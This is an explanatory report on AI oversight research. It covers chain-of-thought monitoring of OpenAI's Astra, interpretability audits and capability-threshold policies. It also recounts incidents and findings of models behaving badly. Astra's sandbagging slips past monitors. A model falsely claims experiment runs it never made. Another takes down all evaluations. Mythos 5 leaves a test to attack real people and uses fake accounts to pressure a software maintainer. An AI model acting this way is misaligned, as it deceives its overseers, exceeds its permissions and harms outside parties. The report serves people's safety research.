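By September 2026, the same evaluations gave worse results. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tended to write less, and what it wrote often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at length. In one test about health questions, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a separate, plausible justification for them.

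Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, though, Astra scored well because it was worse at hiding a violation, and OpenAI did not find that it had tried less hard to hide it. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

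OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own reasoning text on request. In a typical task, the model must solve a problem while reasoning only in lowercase letters. A high score is a bad sign because a model that can follow such instructions might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The institute separately measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, using the time a person would need to solve it as the measure of difficulty.

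| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about the reasoning text obeyed (OpenAI, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens, or text fragments) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about the reasoning text obeyed (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from reasoning alone, after instructions to avoid detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

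OpenAI's controllability figure for GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, was only 1.7%. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented this inability as good news. But controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, and it is still investigating the cause.

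However, controllability is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability across 12 models depended on the instruction the model had to follow and the behaviour the monitor had to detect. The UK AI Security Institute made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability because it had not tested whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. It also cautioned that Astra might have been trained on some of the mathematics problems.

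OpenAI tested evasion mostly by telling the model to avoid detection. The results were worst for sandbagging. On programming tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which checks actions as well as reasoning, caught fewer than half of the cases when Astra was not told to hide, and 2.1% when it was. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. For a developer that relies on tests to find out whether a model has passed a capability threshold, this is the most worrying result in the table.

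In a separate experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target and informed it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. They did not ask it to hide anything, yet the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks than when Astra did not know about the monitor. This is more troubling than if Astra had been following an instruction to hide. But a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack, so the experiment is mainly evidence against relying on the reasoning alone.

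OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. It gave the model difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, and a monitor that could see the full record always detected it. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. But the range of such misconduct grows as models become able to do more without written reasoning, and the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes suggests that this growth is fast.

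The inference may also be too optimistic. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity and tests the lowest three with realistic, hard prediction tasks. Monitoring failed in some cases at all three. A model might need to write something down to reach its answer but leave out the part a monitor needs. OpenAI's mathematics test is direct evidence about one kind of hidden work and shouldn't be generalized to every task that requires reasoning.

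*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. If several indicators deteriorate together, the first unmet condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Developers could choose their own measurement methods, which would let them keep up with new techniques but might make figures hard to compare across companies.

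### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model easy to monitor can mean accepting a weaker or more expensive one, a sacrifice researchers call the monitorability tax. In *CoT Monitoring*, the tax consists of not training strongly against the chain of thought, even though a little of that training improved the agents. Developers who hold back in this way give up some performance now to keep the reasoning faithful enough to monitor.

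OpenAI later applied the term to the choice between a small model that reasons at length and a larger one that reasons briefly. It trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. With longer reasoning, a small model could match a larger one, and it was easier to monitor because more of its work appeared in the text. But the small model needed more computing power per answer. Using that extra power on the large model instead would have produced slightly better answers that were harder to monitor.

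OpenAI described the loss of capability as small but did not give a percentage. It trained each model only once, measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, and did not count the extra time users would wait. Developers also cannot switch to a smaller model for a task that only the largest model can do, and only at full effort. Frontier research is likely to include such tasks, so the tax could be highest in the work that most affects the pace of development.

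The best-known estimate of the compute needed for monitoring comes from an August 2026 TechSpot report, which said monitoring would add roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored models, meaning the computing power they use when they run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the same figure. It doesn't measure how hard the models are to read, because the monitors would need this compute even if the models were perfectly readable.

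A company with a fixed supply of chips for running agents would use about 17% of it for monitors, leaving 83% for the agents. This loss is noticeable but happens only once. If the company's computing power doubled every year, it would make up the difference in a little over three months and then grow as fast as before. The overhead would keep slowing development only if it kept rising, which could happen if each new model needed proportionally more monitoring than the last.

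Building monitors has also delayed work at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its tests had not covered. It restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole tasks, among other changes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, partly to extend its monitoring. These interruptions are better evidence for the descriptive reading than the 20% figure, because work stopped while OpenAI improved its monitoring. However, managers chose to stop the work, as they did in Anthropic's six-week delay.

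### What Pachocki wants monitoring to do

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki treats monitoring as more than a way to catch individual offences. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when instructions are unclear or conflicting or the situation is new. Future models will face situations very unlike their training, and Pachocki wants them to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching. He says no satisfactory theory predicts how training carries over to such situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

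Researchers therefore have to check by observation, and Pachocki considers being able to do so arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques. Without that ability, a company could adopt a technique that worked only on its tests and have no way of finding out. OpenAI has bet mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring for these checks, and Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing".

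He gives three reasons. First, models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the private reasoning. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning. The Astra measurements support the last two. Neither looks like an error that OpenAI could simply correct, since developers would normally welcome greater capability without written reasoning.

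Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, perhaps by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the network. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, is more pessimistic and puts the chances "very high" that in a year chain-of-thought monitoring won't be able to do what developers now use it for. One model's decline is weak evidence for such a confident forecast, but the methods Pachocki is hopeful about are also unproven at this scale.

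Pachocki expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". This is partly a forecast that developers will hold back and partly an argument that they should. A loss of confidence does not stop a training run by itself. Pachocki seems to recognise this, since he also writes that confidence in safety "has to" constrain scaling, and calls for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

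Pachocki also says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible because reasoning models improved. If this remains true, a long halt to capability research might delay some of the tools it was meant to give people time to develop. He favours directing automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and coordinating slowdowns where necessary.

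OpenAI reported the drop in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway, which shows how much discretion a company has when confidence falls. It argued that Astra was better aligned than Sol and that alignment was the main protection. Some of the evidence for better alignment doesn't depend on reading Astra's reasoning. When researchers planted a forbidden shortcut in very difficult hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI also cited a simulation of programming work in which Astra received 53% fewer serious flags from a monitor that relied on the chain of thought. That could mean less misconduct, or misconduct that was harder to see. If monitoring is how a company checks alignment, as Pachocki argues, then better alignment can't fully make up for worse monitoring. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability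 beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify the limit.

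## Looking inside models: what interpretability can support

When a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, as GPT-6 Astra's did, researchers can still examine the numbers the model uses to produce its text. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power.

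Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also bet strongly on a dependable scan for even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such AI would probably arrive before interpretability was ready, so he wanted more researchers in the field and tighter controls on chip exports to China. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

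Anthropic does not seem close to its 2027 goal. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its research could explain many phenomena in models but could not yet fully explain a model's goals and reasoning. One goal in its safety roadmap includes using interpretability on new frontier models, and Anthropic has moderate confidence of achieving that part and high confidence of achieving the rest. Nobody can measure progress toward the 2027 goal exactly, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers get around this by planting flaws in a model and counting how many an investigator finds.

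### The main methods

Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text the network processes. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what a model is computing at a given moment.

In image models, researchers found single positions in these lists, called neurons, that responded to wheels or to cars. They could even see that the car neuron detected wheels below the body of the car. But most neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern spread over many neurons. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but a list of several thousand numbers has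 room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the patterns interfere only slightly.

The simplest way to find such a pattern is a probe. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight to each number in the list. For a new activation *a*, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

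score = w · a + b

A high probe score means the activation resembles those from the dishonest examples. The calculation takes little enough computation to run while a model works. However, a probe detects only what somebody thought to label, and it can learn the wrong thing. If all the dishonest examples were about money, the probe might be detecting money rather than dishonesty.

Steering changes the activations and observes what the model then does. Researchers subtract the average activation for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones. This leaves a direction, *v*, and they add some multiple of it while the model runs:

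a′ = a + αv

If steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour, that direction has some causal influence on the behaviour, which a probe alone can't establish. But strong steering may also have effects the researchers did not intend, and the steered model isn't quite the one customers will use.

A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. One part of it turns an activation into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and another part tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using features:

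loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here *â* is the rebuilt activation, the *f*ᵢ are the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using them. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with a few features, which often match ideas that people recognise. One feature that Anthropic found responded to genres of music that express discontent. Researchers, or another model, name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

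Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Reconstructing the model's internal activations from these features is also imperfect, and nobody knows whether the missing part contains the computation that matters. Features can also be used to steer a model. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

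Circuit tracing follows how a model's features influence one another, from the input to the answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test the resulting diagram of intermediate steps by suppressing "Texas" and checking whether the model still answers "Austin". By April 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. Each tracing explains one answer to one question, so it might not hold when someone words the question differently.

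Newer tools translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, and a natural language autoencoder writes a description of each activation. The sentences are much easier to read than a list of features, but the reader depends on a second model, which may describe the first one wrongly. A related technique from April 2026, introspection adapters, trains a model to report behaviours it picked up in earlier training (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*).

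### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing exercise, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Amodei described an early one at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites as a forerunner a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found the flaw. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the flaw.

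Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

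The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Flaws found, all 56 models |
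|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied first words forced into the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools have a second model write many different prompts and collect the target's responses, without looking inside the target. In one case, the target gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No interpretability tool helped the investigator find this. But when a tool made the target write users' messages, the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this clue in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

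On the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, interpretability tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against confession was tougher, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest targets, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is discouraging because companies most need interpretability for models that conceal their flaws well.

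Some of the failures came from the investigator. When the target had a habit of faking programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty also made them admit to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, so these percentages don't establish a limit on what interpretability can contribute.

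Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of its activations, whereas a flaw that emerged over the whole of training could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also tests tools by how much they help an agent, in this case to predict a model's behaviour, and leaves open whether gains on planted flaws carry over to natural ones.

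Anthropic's exercises that tested more than interpretability gave mixed results. In one, a person using an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the three models to hide. In another, a review found worrying signs of deception in all four models under test, but also milder signs in all four baselines. Anthropic attributed the milder signs to how it had trained the baselines. In a real audit, with no labels to distinguish the models, such warnings would be hard to act on.

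### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up the aim of reverse-engineering networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and helped found the field, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team now prefers work it can check on today's models. Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reported that Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

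*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The researchers learned little from this score because they could not say what a smaller but non-zero error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. They also got poor results when they tried to remove particular knowledge from a model. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought before more elaborate methods.

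Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. After they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

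This is the best evidence that examining a model's internals can correct a behavioural test, and the method was simple. The 8% is approximate, however. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because steering may itself cause misbehaviour, as it caused false confessions in the auditing experiment.

Other researchers disputed the new strategy in comments on the announcement. One argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have said in advance how understanding mechanics would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right over different periods. But a company that has to decide next month whether to release a model needs a method that works by then, and basic science can't be relied on to produce one.

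### Interpretability in release decisions

Every leading developer now has a team working out what its AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though the companies decide when to report worrying behaviour. Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of this work informing a model's release.

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught a consistent bad goal active across a broad variety of situations. It did not think the work would catch misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers had not examined. This limit is basic to the method because activations exist only for the inputs that somebody runs. Interpretability researchers can therefore miss a hidden trigger for the same reason that testers can.

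In April 2026 Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes acted recklessly to complete its tasks. When asked to end one evaluation, it took down all evaluations for all users. According to a summary of the findings in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. Anthropic restricted the model to certain customers, but did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or that its recklessness implied a significantly elevated risk of serious harm.

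Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a more systematic approach. Monitors flagged transcripts of worrying behavior by the model. An investigating agent then read these transcripts alongside a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal state, looking for places where that state differed from what the model had written. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

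In one transcript, from a programming session, the model had no means of running code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively in its runs. The autoencoder's descriptions of that passage included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript alone showed that there had been no runs, but the description adds some evidence that the false report was more than a mistake. In other cases, the model argued at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the readout suggested that it had already decided. If that reading is correct, a monitor of the chain of thought would have been following a debate that did not affect the outcome.

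Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, since earlier models had shown similar ones, and it released the model. The choice of material limits this reassurance. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot, and later training may have changed the model. The monitors had also selected the transcripts for bad behaviour, so the exercise could explain known misconduct but reveal little about misconduct the monitors had missed.

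Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", when it released this model. It attributed the change to incidents of models misbehaving during cybersecurity tests, not to interpretability readouts.

No developer appears to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an interpretability finding. The nearest case is Sonnet 4.5, where steering changed what Anthropic knew about the model's test results, but Anthropic still released it. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic described interpretability as an important part of its alignment assessments. Those assessments can inform a release decision without requiring a model to pass an interpretability test.

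Interpretability could still cause a delay if the analysis is slow. Anthropic warns in its roadmap that applying these techniques to a new frontier model may take longer than the time available before its first release. A company in that position can release the model and finish the analysis afterwards, or it can wait, in which case scarce understanding would limit the pace. If enough qualified people share the work, several person-weeks of analysis can be done in less than several weeks, so the shortage is partly a lack of staff.

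### Whether understanding has to come first

Amodei's case for understanding models first begins with deception. He considers a model's outward behaviour unreliable for the same reason that asking people whether they are terrorists reveals little. He wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work. His argument has grown stronger since 2025 because models have become better at recognising tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

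Defenders of behavioural evidence can point to medicine, where regulators approve drugs that work in trials even if nobody fully understands how. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it detects a test. But researchers can make tests harder to detect, or vary one detail at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still took offensive actions. This cast doubt on the model's stated excuse without anyone examining its activations. But the experiment was possible only because an incident had already occurred,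 and Amodei is concerned about systems whose first serious incident might be too large to learn from.

The behavioural side's best reply is that prompting found more planted flaws than interpretability did in the auditing results. Someone who thinks understanding must come first could answer that those flaws were all visible in behaviour once the investigator asked the right question. Sandbagging may be harder to detect from behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify the sandbagging models. OpenAI's monitors had the same difficulty with Astra, so interpretability probably has the most to offer in detecting sandbagging.

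How much should a company relax when an audit finds nothing? Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw and that its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches a share *d* of such flaws, the chance that remains after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw, finding nothing in an audit that catches 47% of flaws, about the average for interpretability tools on the easiest targets, reduces that chance to 5.6%. An audit that catches 22%, the average for all tools on the hardest targets, reduces it to 8%, and one that catches 90% would reduce it to 1.1%. Anthropic's 2027 goal is to detect "most" problems. An audit that caught just over half would leave a chance of about 5%, which may be acceptable for a chatbot but far too high for an agent that runs a company's research.

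It may never be clear that developers understand a model well enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks whether anyone can be confident of understanding a highly advanced system sufficiently, and suggests that knowing we can't understand it may itself be useful. A developer could then give a poorly understood model fewer permissions, which would restrict how people use it without stopping the development of the next one.

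Some laws already restrict the use of opaque models. Amodei noted that lenders can't use them for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation for each decision. In 2025 he opposed legally requiring companies to scan frontier models, because it was unclear what a law should require them to do. He preferred making companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. A stricter rule would have to specify which flaws a scan must catch and how often, but so far researchers can measure how often a scan catches flaws only when they planted the flaws themselves.

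## Testing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Developers can test what a model can do even when they can't explain how it does it. Many have written policies that tie stronger safeguards to the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. A policy like this could halt development when the required safeguards aren't ready, but only if the tests work and the company keeps its word.

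### How an if-then policy works

A company names a dangerous ability (the capability threshold), tests its models for that ability, and lists the safeguards it commits to using once a model has it. The company may also promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (models that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on who may bypass them, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic put these safeguards in place in May 2025 as a precaution, without being certain that its models had reached the threshold.

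Testing usually starts with the easiest method. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, a developer can first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, experts identify a bottleneck that normally stops attackers, such as laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can have novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such trials give stronger evidence than automated tests, but they take much longer.

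The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has since added safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
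| Due once a model crosses a threshold | Specified protections against weapons; mostly risk reports and safety goals for the other dangers | Safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | A safety case that the company reviews before release |
| Promise to stop | Delay in certain competitive situations | No release without adequate safeguards; at "Critical", no further development | No release until the company accepts the safety case |
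| If rivals do less | Anthropic may continue and explain why | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Adoption of some measures may depend on rivals |

These policies can prevent a disaster only if tests detect the danger before it causes harm. Models must also improve slowly enough for the company to build safeguards after the first warning and before they cross the threshold, and the company has to stop if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

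### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, researchers call the benchmark saturated, because its scores no longer separate one model from another. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, an exam in subjects from history to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020. Frontier models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The best score on a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, has also risen, from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

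METR times hired programmers on tasks of varying length, then estimates how long a task a model can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Testers can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if they have tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours.

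Longer tasks would help. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which an AI company can easily afford. Finding experienced programmers who can take weeks off from their jobs is harder. Lee also points out that long projects in real workplaces have changing goals and depend on other people, and that managers often disagree about whether they went well. Adding more self-contained programming problems wouldn't address these differences.

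Saturation is a problem for threshold policies because an easy test can help rule out danger but can't establish it. A model that fails a basic biology exam is unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be. In explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

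Anthropic had the same trouble with AI research. Until February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

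Two weeks later, the rewritten policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing looks bad, because a threshold doesn't restrain a developer who moves it when models get close. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. The model therefore received some of the scrutiny that crossing the old threshold would have required.

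Deciding whether a model has crossed the higher threshold has also required judgement. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that models had saturated Anthropic's AI research tasks by April, and that Anthropic was less confident that Mythos Preview was below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic was more confident about Claude Opus 5, which it judged was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same title, found that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before, because the best task-based tests had saturated. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached its lower threshold for biological weapons and, "with some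 uncertainty", that it had not reached the higher one.

The judgement of researchers who use a model every day is probably better evidence of whether it could replace them than any benchmark, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but the case for a threshold policy was that outsiders would be able to check the evidence.

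Anthropic has also struggled to define the remaining research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause and the doubling is likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If developers would normally increase their effective computing power ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it 81-fold (9 × 9).

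That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' output. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, but that the company did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark gains had doubled in pace comes closer to the definition, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because the policy also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

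### Models that recognise a test

Better tests would not help if models behaved differently when they noticed they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability, behave unusually well, or do something terrible because it thinks no real people are involved.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of the research systems. Some agents had left the exercise and were acting against real people and organisations.

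CyberScoop reported that two models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

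One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. To examine this, AISI rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 and other models in it, and studied their actions and reasoning. Researchers also asked the models what the exercise allowed and whom an attack would affect, which let them compare the models' answers with their actions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

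As with the package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository, making the situation clearer did not stop the attacks, so the excuse is hard to accept. Mythos 5 may have disbelieved what it was told, since models under test have good reason to suspect a test. That would still be worrying, because a model that keeps disbelieving such information could do the same outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They add that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

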